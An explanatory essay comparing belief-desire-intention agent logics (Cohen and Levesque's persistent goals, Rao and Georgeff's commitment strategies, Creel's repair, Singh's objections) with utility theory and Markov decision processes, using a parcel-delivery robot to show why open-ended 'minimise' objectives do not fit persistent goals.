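# Quantitative goals in agent formalisms: persistent goals and utility functions compared

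## Background: beliefs, goals, intentions and utilities

An agent formalism is a mathematical description of what an agent believes, what it wants and how it chooses actions. Formalisms differ in how they represent what the agent wants. Theories of belief, desire and intention (BDI), which philosophers and computer scientists developed in the 1980s and early 1990s, use conditions for the agent to make true or keep true. Decision theory, which is older, ranks outcomes, assigns them numbers called utilities that reflect the ranking, and has the agent choose the action with the highest expected utility. Everyday instructions often mix the two approaches.

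An operator might give a delivery robot three instructions for the morning: deliver ten parcels, keep the battery above 20%, and minimize the mean delivery time. The robot has three plans.

| Plan | Parcels delivered | Mean delivery time | Lowest battery level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 40 minutes | 25% |
| B | 10 | 30 minutes | 21% |
| C | 9 | 20 minutes | 35% |

Delivering ten parcels is an achievement goal: a condition that the robot believes false now and that should be true later. Keeping the battery above 20% is a maintenance goal, a condition that should go on holding. Each plan either meets these two goals or fails them. A and B meet both, and C misses the first by one parcel. "As short as possible" works differently. It is an open-ended objective, for which no stated condition counts as finished, and it ranks C first, B second and A third. A fourth plan with a mean of 19 minutes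 would outrank all of them. (C's mean covers only the nine parcels that arrive, so leaving a distant parcel on board may be part of the reason why the figure is so low.)

Most people would pick B here, treating the first two instructions as requirements and the third as a way to rank the plans that meet them. The requirements rule out C, and the ranking puts B above A.

### Possible worlds and modal operators

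BDI logics describe beliefs and goals using possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. Suppose a robot knows that the street door of an office block is open but does not know whether the lift works. Two worlds fit its information, one where the lift works and one where it is broken. The robot believes that the door is open because this is true in both worlds. It has no belief either way about the lift.

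The word "not" turns a sentence into a new one whose truth depends only on the old sentence in the same world. A modal operator also turns a sentence into a new one, but the truth of the new sentence depends on the old one in other worlds. An accessibility relation picks out which worlds matter. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, define the belief operator this way:

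BEL(φ) is true in world w at time t if and only if φ is true at t in every world that the belief relation links to w at t.

The operators GOAL and INTEND have the same definition, each with its own relation. GOAL (sometimes written CHOOSE) therefore represents what holds in all the worlds an agent has chosen. A world is either chosen or not, so the relation does not indicate which of two chosen worlds is better, or by how much.

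Rao and Georgeff let an agent's desires conflict but require its goals to be consistent, and they require the agent to believe that it can achieve them. They express the second requirement through sub-worlds, which keep only some of a world's possible futures. Every world the agent believes possible must have a sub-world among its goal worlds, but a goal world need not be a sub-world of any world the agent believes possible. This handles an old puzzle about whether an agent must also have as goals the side effects it expects. For example, a patient may have the goal of getting a tooth filled while believing that a filling always brings pain. The pain need not be a goal, because a goal must hold in every goal world, and the goal worlds may include one in which the filling comes without pain, even though the patient believes no such world possible.

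Goals also need a way to speak of time. Two temporal operators do most of the work, "eventually" (written ◇) and "always" (written □), and both apply to a path, an infinite sequence of moments starting now:

- ◇p is true on a path if p is true at some moment on it, the present included.
- □p is true on a path if p is true at every moment on it. This is the same as ¬◇¬p: at no moment does p fail.

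The operator's first two instructions become ◇(delivered = 10) and □(battery > 20%). Both contain numbers, but each formula is either true or false of a path. ◇ sets no deadline, so a robot that delivers the tenth parcel next year still satisfies the first formula. That formula can be confirmed from a finite log of the robot's run but not refuted, because the deliveries could still happen later. A single reading of 19% refutes the battery formula, but no finite number of good readings can confirm it.

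*Intention is choice with commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) treats each world as a single time-line. Rao and Georgeff instead treat each world as a tree with one past and many branches, which represent the different futures open to an agent with a choice. They add two operators, *optional* and *inevitable*. A path formula is optional if it is true of at least one path from the present moment, and inevitable if it is true of all of them. In their example, it is optional that Mary will always live in Australia and inevitable that the world will eventually end. Plans A, B and C are three branches in the robot's tree, and the robot delivers all ten parcels on two of them.

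This structure resembles the decision trees used in decision theory, which have chance nodes, where the environment determines what happens, and decision nodes, where the agent does. Rao and Georgeff match each arc from a chance node to a separate possible world, and each arc from a decision node to a branch within a world. A decision tree also has probabilities on its chance arcs and values at its tips, but the belief and goal relations defined above include neither.

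### Bratman's account of intention

The concept of intention in belief-desire-intention (BDI) models comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. *Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman 1984) argues that intentions cannot be reduced to combinations of desires and beliefs, as many earlier philosophers had held. On the earlier view, to intend to start the car is to want to start it and to believe certain things about doing so. Bratman argued that people are "planning creatures" who decide in advance what they will do, sometimes between options they find equally attractive, and then organise their later conduct around the decision, and that desires do not play this role. Someone who knows there is time for only one can rationally want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, but cannot rationally intend both, because no plan consistent with their beliefs could include both.

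In the summary of Bratman's theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), intentions are "conduct-controlling pro-attitudes", which people tend to keep without reconsidering them and which feed into reasoning about means. Wooldridge and Jennings, in their survey page *Cohen and Levesque – intention* (1994), list seven properties that Cohen and Levesque drew from Bratman. The first three are the roles that an intention plays:

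1. It poses a problem of means. Once the robot intends to take a parcel to the fourth floor, it has to find a way up.
2. It filters options. The robot sets aside any new errand that would make the delivery impossible.
3. It leads the agent to track success. If nobody answers the door, the robot registers that the delivery has failed and is inclined to try again.

The other four concern belief and side effects. An agent believes its intentions are possible, does not believe it will fail to carry them out, in some circumstances believes it will succeed, and need not intend every side effect it expects.

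Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, list the same first two of the three roles, but their third is an influence on belief. For example, a woman who plans to attend a meeting can assume she will be there when she makes her other plans. They mainly want to explain why an agent with limited computing power should have plans. Deliberation takes time, and the longer it lasts, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine its assumptions. Plans reduce the amount of deliberation. In the architecture they propose, one component suggests means to ends that the agent already intends, and another suggests options when the environment changes. A filter then removes options that are incompatible with existing plans. This early BDI design already had a deliberation process for weighing the remaining options against each other.

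Some philosophers doubt that rationality requires people to stick to their plans. Bratman defended the requirement on pragmatic grounds, arguing that agents who keep their intentions stable and consistent do better, in the long run, at getting what they rationally want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a dilemma for this defence. If the benefits of the general habit give the agent a reason for each particular act, then even a foolish decision gives the agent a reason to carry it out. If they do not, the agent has good reason to keep up a habit that sometimes makes it act irrationally. Bratman later added that consistency and coherence also serve a kind of self-governance that has value in itself, while some critics deny that these requirements exist and hold that there are only the ordinary reasons for and against each action. The second half of the dilemma is less troubling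 for a designer of artificial agents than for a philosopher, because a rule that does well over many runs can be worth building in even if it errs on some.

Computer scientists developed Bratman's account into logics and programming systems. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, distinguish the philosophical theory from the logics that give it a precise semantics and from the programming systems that use beliefs, desires and intentions as data structures. Cohen and Levesque's logic defines intention in terms of choice and commitment, using the persistent goal, which an agent keeps at least until it believes the goal is achieved or impossible. Rao and Georgeff's logic gives intention its own operator. John Pollock's *Planning Agents* identifies PRS, a system Georgeff and Lansky described in 1987, as the first implemented BDI architecture.

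Agiollo and Omicini informally describe desires as an agent's "goals, preferences, and values", but in the logic, the GOAL operator directly covers only goals. It can represent a preference only if someone first restates it as a condition that is true or false in each world.

### Preferences, utility and expected utility

Bratman and colleagues observed that AI planning and decision theory had each worked on half of the problem. AI planning programs searched for a sequence of actions that would achieve a given goal, while decision theorists took the alternatives as given and asked how to weigh them.

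The weighing starts from a preference ordering. For any two outcomes, the agent prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them (completeness), and if it prefers x to y and y to z, it prefers x to z (transitivity). On the reading above, the robot's operator prefers B's outcome to A's and A's to C's. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the preferred outcome gets the higher number. For B, A and C, the assignments 3, 2, 1 and 100, 2, 1 both represent the operator's ordering. A utility is *ordinal* if its numbers represent only the order, so the size of the gaps between them has no meaning.

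Once the results of actions are uncertain, order alone no longer settles the choice. Suppose, for this one calculation, that plan B might go wrong: in heavy traffic the battery runs flat and the robot stalls with most of its parcels on board. Let the operator's utilities be 1 for B going as planned, 0.8 for the outcome of A, which is certain, and 0 for a stall. The expected utility of a plan is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

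EU(plan) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + …

If a stall has probability 0.1, the expected utility of B is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. This is higher than A's 0.8, so the operator should choose B. If a stall has probability 0.25, B's expected utility falls to 0.75 and A is the better choice.

Squaring all the utilities gives 1, 0.64 and 0, which preserves their order but reverses the choice. With a stall probability of 0.25, plan B again scores 0.75, which now beats A's 0.64. Expected utility therefore needs *cardinal* numbers, in which the relative size of the gaps has meaning.

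In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard account of how utilities can be derived from preferences. They considered an agent's preferences among lotteries, which are gambles with known probabilities over outcomes. They showed that if these preferences satisfy four conditions, there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The first two conditions are completeness and transitivity. The third, continuity, means that if x is better than y and y is better than z, some gamble between x and z is exactly as good as y. The fourth, independence, means that if the agent prefers one lottery to another, mixing both with the same third lottery in the same proportion does not reverse the preference. Critics attack independence most often, because people's choices violate it in regular patterns, one of which Maurice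 Allais described in 1953.

Continuity also makes it possible to measure utility. The best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0. For any outcome in between, there is a gamble between the best and worst that the agent finds exactly as good as having that outcome for certain, and the outcome's utility is the chance of the best outcome in that gamble. If plan A has a utility of 0.8, the operator is indifferent between A for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of B succeeding and a 20% chance of a stall.

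The operator's preferences fix the 0.8, but the 1 and 0 at the two ends are arbitrary, and any other pair would do as long as the better outcome gets the higher number. This is why the theorem determines utilities only up to scale and zero point, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same temperatures. If we multiply every utility in the example by 100 and add 50, A scores 130 and B, with a stall probability of 0.1, scores 140, so B still wins. It makes no sense to call one outcome "twice as good" as another, since shifting the zero point changes that ratio. Ratios between differences in utility stay the same, so on every permitted scale the step from a stall to the outcome of A is four times the step from there to B's success.

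Utility in this sense represents an agent's preferences. The theorem does not require the agent to compute anything, and the four conditions are the only limits it places on what the agent may prefer.

### Markov decision processes

The calculation above treats a plan as a single choice, but a robot acts many times in a morning. The usual model for repeated choice is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward function that gives a number at each step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, and the agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. Many versions multiply later rewards by a discount factor below 1, so that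 they count for less.

For the robot, a state could record its position, its battery level and the parcels still on board. One possible reward is −1 per minute for each undelivered parcel. If delivery times are measured from the start of the morning, plan A totals −400 (ten parcels at a mean of 40 minutes) and plan B totals −300. Plan C totals −180 for its nine deliveries, plus −1 for every minute that the tenth parcel stays on board. Assuming that all the other deliveries are finished when counting stops, C scores higher than B if counting stops before minute 120 and lower if it stops later. This reward does not include the battery limit.

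Reward and utility are easy to confuse because both are numbers that the agent should make large. A reward is assigned to a single step, whereas the utilities above are assigned to whole outcomes. In a Markov decision process, the accumulated reward serves as the utility of a complete run, and the expected accumulated reward serves as the expected utility.

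## Achievement goals and persistent goals in Cohen and Levesque's logic

The GOAL operator describes an agent's choices at a single moment, so an agent could choose one set of worlds at nine o'clock and a different set a minute later. Bratman's intentions are more stable. Cohen and Levesque added stability by specifying when an agent may drop a goal. Their theory takes belief, goal and the order of events as basic and defines commitment and intention in terms of them. It is a specification for designers, and an agent can satisfy it without reasoning in the logic.

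### Worlds as courses of events

Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, restates the 1990 theory and then amends it. A possible world in this theory is a function from the integers to types of event. The integers stand for moments, so a world is an endless list of events, one after another, with no branches. Two operators describe an agent's place in the list:

- HAPPENS(a) is true if the event or sequence of events a comes next.
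- DONE(a) is true if a has just finished.

HAPPENS(x, a) and DONE(x, a) also specify that agent x performs a. A semicolon joins events in order, and a question mark turns a formula into a test, which takes no time and succeeds only if the formula is true. HAPPENS(a; p?) therefore means that a comes next and p is true when a ends. "Eventually p" (◇p) is short for "there is some sequence of events e such that HAPPENS(e; p?)".

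The belief and goal relations each always reach at least one world, so the agent's beliefs are consistent with each other, and so are its goals. The belief relation is also transitive and Euclidean, so the agent is aware of what it believes and what it does not.

The constraint called *realism* connects the two relations by requiring every chosen world to be among the worlds the agent believes possible. A robot cannot choose a world in which the lift works if it is sure that the lift is broken. A less welcome consequence is that BEL(p) implies GOAL(p), because anything true in all the believed worlds is also true in all the chosen ones. If the robot believes that the sun will set tonight, the sunset is one of its GOALs. Similarly, if it has p as a GOAL and believes that p implies q, it also has q as a GOAL. GOAL therefore covers whatever the agent accepts as part of its chosen future, including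 things it does not care about.

### From achievement goals to persistent goals

An achievement goal narrows this down to things that have yet to happen. The first step is an operator for "not now, but later":

LATER(p) ≡ ¬p ∧ ◇p

A-GOAL(p) ≡ GOAL(LATER(p)) ∧ BEL(¬p)

An agent has p as an achievement goal if it believes that p is false now and, in all its chosen worlds, p is false now and true later. The belief condition excludes agents that are unsure whether p is true. For example, a robot that does not know whether a parcel has arrived does not have its arrival as an achievement goal, although it may have the goal of finding out.

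Persistence needs one more operator. BEFORE(p, q) means that if q comes true from now on, p comes true no later than q does. The persistent goal is then:

P-GOAL(p) ≡ GOAL(LATER(p)) ∧ BEL(¬p) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(p) ∨ BEL(□¬p), ¬GOAL(LATER(p)))

In words, the agent has p as an achievement goal and will not drop the goal that p come true later unless it has come to believe either that p is true or that p will never be true.

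Under realism, each of these two beliefs forces the agent to drop the goal. If the agent believes p, then p is true in all its chosen worlds, so LATER(p), which requires p to be false now, is false in all of them. If the agent believes that p will never be true, then p is false at every later moment in its chosen worlds. The goal therefore ends at the moment the belief begins, and BEFORE has to allow both to happen at the same time.

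Cohen and Levesque also wanted agents to be able to hold a goal for a reason, such as a belief or some further goal. The relativised persistent goal adds a condition q that represents the reason:

P-GOAL(p, q) ≡ GOAL(LATER(p)) ∧ BEL(¬p) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(p) ∨ BEL(□¬p) ∨ BEL(¬q), ¬GOAL(LATER(p)))

The agent may now also drop the goal if it comes to believe that q is false. It does not have to, because p may still be false and achievable.

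The BEFORE clause concerns the actual course of events, so whether a robot has a persistent goal at nine o'clock depends on what it does with the goal for the rest of the day. Two robots with identical beliefs and choices at nine can therefore differ in whether they have the persistent goal. Creel points out that an agent need not be aware of the clause, so it can be wrong about its own commitments.

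Having a persistent goal that two things both be true is also different from having a persistent goal for each. A robot with the persistent goal that parcels 7 and 8 both be at their destinations need not have a persistent goal about parcel 7, because it may have already delivered that parcel. A robot can also have one persistent goal of being in the lobby and another of being on the roof without having the persistent goal of being in both places at once.

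### Parcel 7

Let p be "parcel 7 is delivered" and let q be "the operator wants parcel 7 delivered". At 9:00 the robot adopts the persistent goal of p relative to q. The parcel is on board, so the robot believes that p is false. The parcel arrives in some of the worlds the robot believes possible and never arrives in others. The robot chooses only worlds in which it arrives.

At 9:20 the robot rings at the flat and nobody answers. It still believes q and still believes that p is false, but it does not believe that p will always be false, because the recipient may come home. It therefore has no permitted ground for dropping the goal, and keeps it. This is how the theory represents Bratman's observation that agents track their attempts and are inclined to try again. However, the definition requires only that the robot keep choosing worlds in which the parcel arrives, not that it ring a second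 time.

The robot must keep its goal in some situations where a person might give up. A second trip to the fourth floor may delay every other parcel, but the definition does not mention delay. If the robot hands the parcel to a neighbour and is unsure whether the neighbour has passed it on, it must keep choosing worlds in which the parcel has not yet arrived. Nor can it drop the goal because it is confident of success, since believing that the delivery will succeed is different from believing that it has succeeded.

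The goal can end in three ways:

- The recipient takes the parcel at 10:35, and the robot believes p.
- The lift doors crush the parcel, and the robot believes that p will never be true.
- The operator cancels the order, and the robot believes that q is false. It may then drop the goal.

All three cases depend on what the robot believes. If it misreads a door number and leaves the parcel with a stranger, it believes p and the goal ends. The definition does not require it to take up the goal again when it discovers the mistake.

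Without the reason q, the robot would have to keep the goal of delivering the parcel even after the order was cancelled. Rao and Georgeff describe such an agent as "fanatically committed".

### Two definitions of intention

An intention, in this theory, is a persistent goal about the agent's own conduct. There is one definition for intending an action and another for intending that something be true:

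INTEND₁(a) ≡ P-GOAL(DONE(x, BEL(HAPPENS(a))?; a))

The agent is committed to having done an action *a* immediately after believing that it was about to do *a*. If a robot intends to ring a doorbell and accidentally brushes the button with a parcel, it has rung the bell but has not fulfilled its intention.

INTEND₂(p) ≡ P-GOAL(∃e DONE(x, [BEL(∃e′ HAPPENS(x, e′; p?)) ∧ ¬GOAL(¬HAPPENS(x, e; p?))]?; e; p?))

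The agent is committed to having brought about p through some course of action e. Just before starting e, it must have believed that something it was about to do would make p true, and its goals must not have ruled out e making p true. The agent does not need a complete plan in advance.

The condition on e deals with a case from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, which Creel retells. A man sets out by car to kill his uncle. Thinking about the killing upsets him so much that he crashes on the way and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. He has killed his uncle, but he did not do what he intended. Under INTEND₂, the crash does not fulfil the intention, because it was not among the ways of killing his uncle that his chosen worlds left open.

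### From persistence to achievement

The theory also includes the assumption of *no infinite persistence*:

◇¬GOAL(LATER(p))

For any p, there is some moment, now or in the future, when the agent does not have the goal that p come true later. The idea is that no agent pursues a goal forever.

An agent is *competent* about p if it is right whenever it believes p. Formally, COMPETENT(p) ≡ BEL(p) → KNOW(p), where knowledge is defined as true belief. A competent agent may still fail to believe p when p is true.

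The theorem that Cohen and Levesque call "From persistence to eventualities" uses competence to connect an agent's goals to what happens in the world:

P-GOAL(p) ∧ □COMPETENT(p) ∧ ¬BEFORE(BEL(□¬p), ¬GOAL(LATER(p))) → ◇p

If an agent has a persistent goal of p, is always competent about p, and will not come to believe that p will never be true before dropping the goal, then p eventually becomes true. The third condition, a negated BEFORE clause, means that at some moment the agent has dropped the goal without having come to believe that p will never be true. An agent can drop a persistent goal this way only if it has come to believe p by then. Since the agent is competent about p, p was true when the agent believed it.

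In this form, the theorem requires that the agent drop the goal at some point. The assumption of no infinite persistence makes the conditions easier to meet, because the agent eventually drops every goal. The theorem then guarantees that a competent agent with a persistent goal will achieve it, as long as the agent never believes the goal is impossible.

### Singh's three objections

Munindar Singh criticised the theory in *A Critical Examination of the Cohen-Levesque Theory of Intentions* (1992), and Creel quotes his main examples. Singh had made a separate argument about commitment and expected utility a year earlier.

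In one example, p is "Helmut Kohl is on top of Mount Everest". Kohl was the German chancellor at the time. Singh supposes that he himself has p as a persistent goal, never comes to believe it impossible, and is always competent about it. These assumptions about Singh's state of mind imply that Kohl will stand on the summit, even if Singh does nothing to bring this about and Kohl neither tries to get there nor knows that anyone has the goal.

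Singh gave two reasons for the failure. First, the assumption of no infinite persistence does not stop an agent from putting off action for as long as it has the goal. Second, the theory has no fairness assumption, under which an agent that repeatedly tries an action eventually succeeds. In the Everest example, if Kohl never climbs the mountain, the natural description is that Singh never gives up his idle hope, and never believes either that Kohl has climbed it or that he cannot. The theory's ban on infinite persistence rules this case out.

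The second objection concerns repeated actions. Cohen and Levesque claimed that an agent who intends to do a and then b also intends to do a. Creel gives the example of a climber who has to jump up and then grab the edge of a cliff. He jumps, misses the edge, lands, and wants to jump again. In the theory, he can still intend the whole sequence, because he has not completed it, but he cannot intend the jump. An intention is a kind of achievement goal, which the agent must believe to be false. The theory also assumes that agents always know which basic actions they have just performed, so the climber knows that he has just done what he would be intending to do.

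In Singh's last example, a man who runs a cafeteria has two orders, one for tea and one for coffee. For each order he must pick up a cup, fill it, and take it to the table. He picks up a cup before deciding which drink to pour, because that depends on which is ready and whether someone is blocking the way to one of the pots. If he then pours coffee and serves it, INTEND₁ requires him to have believed, before picking up the cup, that he was about to carry out all three steps for coffee. He did not believe this, so serving the coffee does not fulfil his intention to serve it. Creel replies that the man could still have both persistent goals, since he might expect to carry out each sequence in the required way on some later occasion. This reply allows him to have both intentions, but it still conflicts with the ordinary judgement that he has just fulfilled one of them.

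### The repair and its costs

In 2007, Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, a paper that shares its title with the thesis, proposed a repair. They kept the persistent goal and replaced the definitions of intention. A *weak* intention is a commitment to bring something about oneself, with or without a plan:

WEAK-INTEND₂(p) ≡ P-GOAL(∃a DONE(x, a; p?))

A *strong* intention adds the belief that some particular course of action, starting now, will succeed:

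INTEND₂′(p) ≡ ∃e (WEAK-INTEND₂(p) ∧ BEL(HAPPENS(x, e; p?)))

This solves the cafeteria problem. The man has weak intentions to serve tea and to serve coffee, and he can pick up a cup while both options are open. He forms a strong intention when he settles on a drink.

For repeated actions, Creel and colleagues require an agent to intend an action together with an outcome. They represent an outcome s as a set of possible worlds and introduce a new test, s¿, which succeeds if the current world belongs to that set:

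WEAK-INTEND₁(a) ≡ ∃s P-GOAL(DONE(x, a; s¿))

The strong version, INTEND₁′, adds the belief that action a is about to happen with that outcome. A lumberjack can then intend one stroke of the axe after another, because each stroke is supposed to make a deeper cut than the last. Cohen and Levesque conclude that agents should intend actions for their effects rather than for their own sake.

To deal with the Everest example, they add an assumption of *no infinite deferral*:

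P-GOAL(p) ∧ ¬BEFORE(BEL(□¬p), ¬GOAL(LATER(p))) → ◇INTEND₂′(p)

If an agent has a persistent goal and will drop it without first coming to believe it is impossible, the agent must at some point form a strong intention to achieve it.

The repair has several drawbacks, the most serious of which concerns repeated actions. A world in this theory is an entire course of events, so whether it belongs to s cannot change over time. Suppose the lumberjack has just made one cut and wants to make a second with outcome s. The second cut has that outcome in all his chosen worlds, so all of them belong to s. But then "he has just made a cut, and the test s¿ succeeds" is already true after the first cut. An achievement goal must be false now and true later, so this cannot be one. On the definition as printed, the lumberjack still cannot intend the second cut. One possible fix would be to define an outcome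 as a set of world-moment pairs, so that the test could fail after the first cut and succeed after the second.

Another drawback is that a strong intention requires certainty. The agent must believe that its present course of action will succeed, which means that it succeeds in every world consistent with the agent's beliefs. A robot that always sees some chance that nobody is home therefore never strongly intends to deliver a parcel. Yet under the ban on infinite deferral, any agent that meets the ban's conditions must form a strong intention sooner or later.

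The ban also leaves part of the Everest problem unsolved. The theorem still holds, because its proof uses only the definitions of competence and the persistent goal, which have not changed. If Singh never believes the ascent impossible and eventually drops the goal, Kohl still reaches the summit. Under the ban, Singh must also be sure at some point that he is about to put Kohl there himself, but the assumption does not require him to be right.

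Creel and colleagues acknowledge that a weak intention can be fulfilled by accident, so the nephew who runs over his uncle fulfils his weak intention to kill him, although he had no strong intention to do it that way. They also acknowledge that the amended theory keeps some of the problem of side effects and all of the problem of logical omniscience, in which agents believe every logical truth and everything that follows from their beliefs.

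### Rao and Georgeff's alternative

Rao and Georgeff give intention its own operator, INTEND, rather than defining it in terms of goals. The operator's relation picks out the worlds that the agent has committed to trying to realise. Each believed world must have a sub-world among the goal worlds, and each goal world must have a sub-world among the intention worlds. An agent can therefore intend to deliver a parcel only if delivery is a goal and the agent believes it possible.

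This approach also gives up realism, so BEL(p) no longer implies GOAL(p). The robot can believe that the sun will set without having the sunset as a goal. Rao and Georgeff argue that the 1990 theory avoids unwanted side effects only through the timing of persistent goals. A patient who wants a filling avoids a persistent goal of being in pain if she later stops believing that fillings hurt. If she always believes it, she is committed to the pain as well, except in trivial cases. In the branching-time logic, she can always believe it and still not intend the pain.

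The branches of each world's tree also record whether an action succeeded or failed. Rao and Georgeff give the example of a thief: robbing a bank, failing to rob it and never trying have quite different consequences. An agent that intends a basic action does it, in the sense that it makes the attempt, and the environment determines whether the attempt succeeds. Another axiom requires every intention to end at some time on every branch. (This would apply even to maintenance goals, though the authors note that one could restrict the axiom to actions.)

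Commitment is a separate matter, which a designer settles by adding an axiom about how intentions change. The axiom for *blind commitment* is:

INTEND(inevitable ◇p) → inevitable (INTEND(inevitable ◇p) U BEL(p))

The operator U means "until", though the second condition may never come true. If the agent intends that p inevitably come true, it keeps the intention until it believes p. The other two strategies each add another reason to drop the intention.

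| Commitment | The agent may drop the intention once it | If the robot sees parcel 7 crushed | If the operator cancels a delivery that is still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | believes p | must keep the intention | must keep the intention |
| Single-minded | believes p, or no longer believes p is an option | may drop it | must keep the intention |
| Open-minded | believes p, or no longer has p as a possible outcome among its goals | may drop it | may drop it if delivery is no longer a goal |

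A blindly committed robot cannot consistently recognise that the parcel can no longer be delivered. It can keep its intention to deliver only if it believes delivery is still possible, and it can drop that intention only if it believes the parcel has been delivered.

Rao and Georgeff compare the persistent goal to single-minded commitment by a competent agent, and the relativised form to open-minded commitment by a competent agent. The match is not exact, because a persistent goal ends when the agent believes that success is impossible, while a single-minded agent may give up as soon as it stops believing that success is possible. If the robot hears a crunch from the lift doors and is unsure whether success is still possible, single-minded commitment lets it drop the intention, but a persistent goal does not.

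All three strategies lead to theorems much like the one about Kohl. A blindly committed agent inevitably comes to believe that it has succeeded, because every intention must end and a blind one can end only this way. A single-minded agent comes to the same belief if, until then, it continues to believe that success is an option, and an open-minded agent does if it keeps the goal until then. If the agents' beliefs are also true, they actually succeed. Rao and Georgeff saw the weakness in these results a year before Singh published his objections. The proofs never use the axiom that intentions lead to action, so the results hold whether or not the agent acts on its intentions. They also observed that single-minded and open-minded agents do not control whether their conditions are met.

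Their remedy was a further theorem about a single-minded agent that does only what it intends. The theorem applies when the agent intends one basic action at every moment and, if it believes beforehand that the goal will still be achievable after the action, still believes so afterwards. Such an agent will come to believe that it has achieved the goal. It therefore has a reason to act on its intentions, because it can work out that it might fail if it did something else. However, the agent is sure to keep believing that the goal is achievable only if nothing unexpected happens, and a broken lift is enough to change that belief. The proof also still depends on the axiom that every intention must end.

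Because commitment is a separate axiom, designers can mix strategies. Rao and Georgeff suggest an agent that is open-minded about its ends and single-minded about its means. Such a robot could give up delivering parcel 7 for another errand, but it would keep to its chosen route as long as it believed the route was possible. Rao and Georgeff leave open how an agent should form its intentions and when a change of circumstances should lead it to deliberate again.

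## Why "maximise" and "keep improving" do not fit a persistent goal

A persistent goal lasts at least until the agent believes it achieved or impossible. The operator's third instruction, to minimise the mean delivery time, contains no condition that the robot could believe achieved. To use Cohen and Levesque's definition, a designer has to restate the instruction as a condition that is false now and could be true later. At least five restatements are possible, and each loses part of what the operator meant. The arguments below are derived from the definitions, not taken from published results, except where an author is named.

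Below, "mean ≤ 40" is short for "the round has finished, and its mean delivery time was at most 40 minutes". Minimising a quantity is the same as maximising its negative, so the arguments apply to both.

### Reaching the maximum

The most direct restatement is p = "the value is at its maximum". For the robot, this means finishing the round with the lowest possible mean. The restatement works if the robot has a short list of plans and knows how each will turn out. Plan B has the lowest mean of the plans that deliver all ten parcels, so the robot chooses only worlds in which it carries out B.

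Sometimes there is no maximum. Suppose the robot can always save more time by planning the route for longer the night before, so that it can achieve a mean of 30 + 1/n minutes for any positive whole number n, but never 30. It could always have achieved a lower mean than it did. If the robot knows this, it believes that p will never be true. Realism then makes p false throughout its chosen worlds, so it cannot adopt the goal. An agent that maximises expected utility has no best option either, but its utilities still rank 30.5 minutes above 31.

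A maximum can also become unattainable. Suppose p is "the round ends with a mean of 30 minutes", and at 9:30 a road closure makes plan B impossible. The robot now believes that p will never be true and has to drop the goal. Plan A would still give a mean of 40 minutes, but p is false whether the robot carries out A or spends the day in the depot, so the definition does not require it to choose the second-best plan.

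A designer could define p as "the mean is the lowest still attainable", which would shift to 40 minutes once the road closes. However, "attainable" concerns what could have happened, and each world in the 1990 theory is a single course of events, so the designer would have to add a primitive predicate for it. Rao and Georgeff's branching worlds can express the idea more directly, as "the robot takes a branch with mean x, and no branch has a lower mean". This formula is still false on every branch except the best ones, however close the other branches' means are to the lowest.

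The robot may also reach the maximum without being able to tell. It then never believes p and must keep choosing worlds where the maximum still lies ahead. Herzig and Lorini (2009), in *Individual and Collective Intentionality*, give an extreme example. Under the original definition, an agent can have the achievement goal "p is true and I do not believe p", which it could never believe it had achieved. They change the definition so that the agent aims to *believe* p. An agent then recognises success whenever it achieves a goal, but a robot that expects never to find out whether its mean was the lowest cannot have the goal of reaching the lowest mean.

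### Thresholds

A threshold goal such as "mean ≤ 40" does not require knowing the maximum. Plans A, B and C all meet it, with means of 40, 30 and 20 minutes. Also requiring ten parcels rules out C but does not distinguish A from B, although the operator prefers B. Lowering the threshold to 30 leaves only B, but the designer needs to know B's mean to pick that number. A threshold of 25 would rule out both A and B.

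The designer could instead give the robot a separate goal for every level (mean ≤ 40, mean ≤ 39 and so on). Many of these goals are impossible, and realism excludes them. If the robot is sure that no round can have a mean below 20 minutes, it cannot have the goal mean ≤ 19 or any lower one.

Limiting the goals to levels the robot believes it can reach works better. With only plans A and B, the robot has the goals "mean ≤ 40", "mean ≤ 30" and those for the levels in between. Only B meets all of them, so the robot chooses B. When the road closes, it drops every goal below 40 but keeps "mean ≤ 40", so it chooses A. The goals together rank the two plans, although no single goal does.

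This approach handles uncertainty badly. In this logic, an agent believes something is possible if it has not ruled it out. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the roads are empty and everyone is waiting at the door, which would give a mean of 12 minutes. The robot then has the persistent goal of 12 minutes and can choose only worlds in which it achieves that mean, until it comes to believe that it cannot. The same would be true if the chance were one in a million.

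The approach also fails when there is no best level. If the possible round times are 30 + 1/n minutes, every level above 30 is attainable, but no round meets all of them. Every chosen world would have to meet all of them, so there would be no chosen worlds, and the theory requires at least one.

This last problem does not arise for quantities that build up over time, such as the total number of parcels delivered. A robot can have a goal for every total it has yet to reach without contradiction, because it will eventually reach each one if it keeps delivering forever. However, a robot that delivers only one parcel a year would also reach every total.

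### Always eventually higher

"Keep improving" seems to describe a pattern over time rather than a level. Let v be the robot's score for each day. An obvious formula is:

K: □∀x(v = x → ◇(v > x))

In words, whatever the score is on any day, it is higher on some later day.

Suppose a robot scores 1 − 1/n on day n, which gives 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. Its scores rise every day and satisfy K, but they never reach 1. A second robot's score jumps to 5 on day 2 and stays there. It does better than the first robot every day from then on, but its scores do not satisfy K. A robot can also satisfy K while scoring zero every other day, as long as its scores on the remaining days keep rising.

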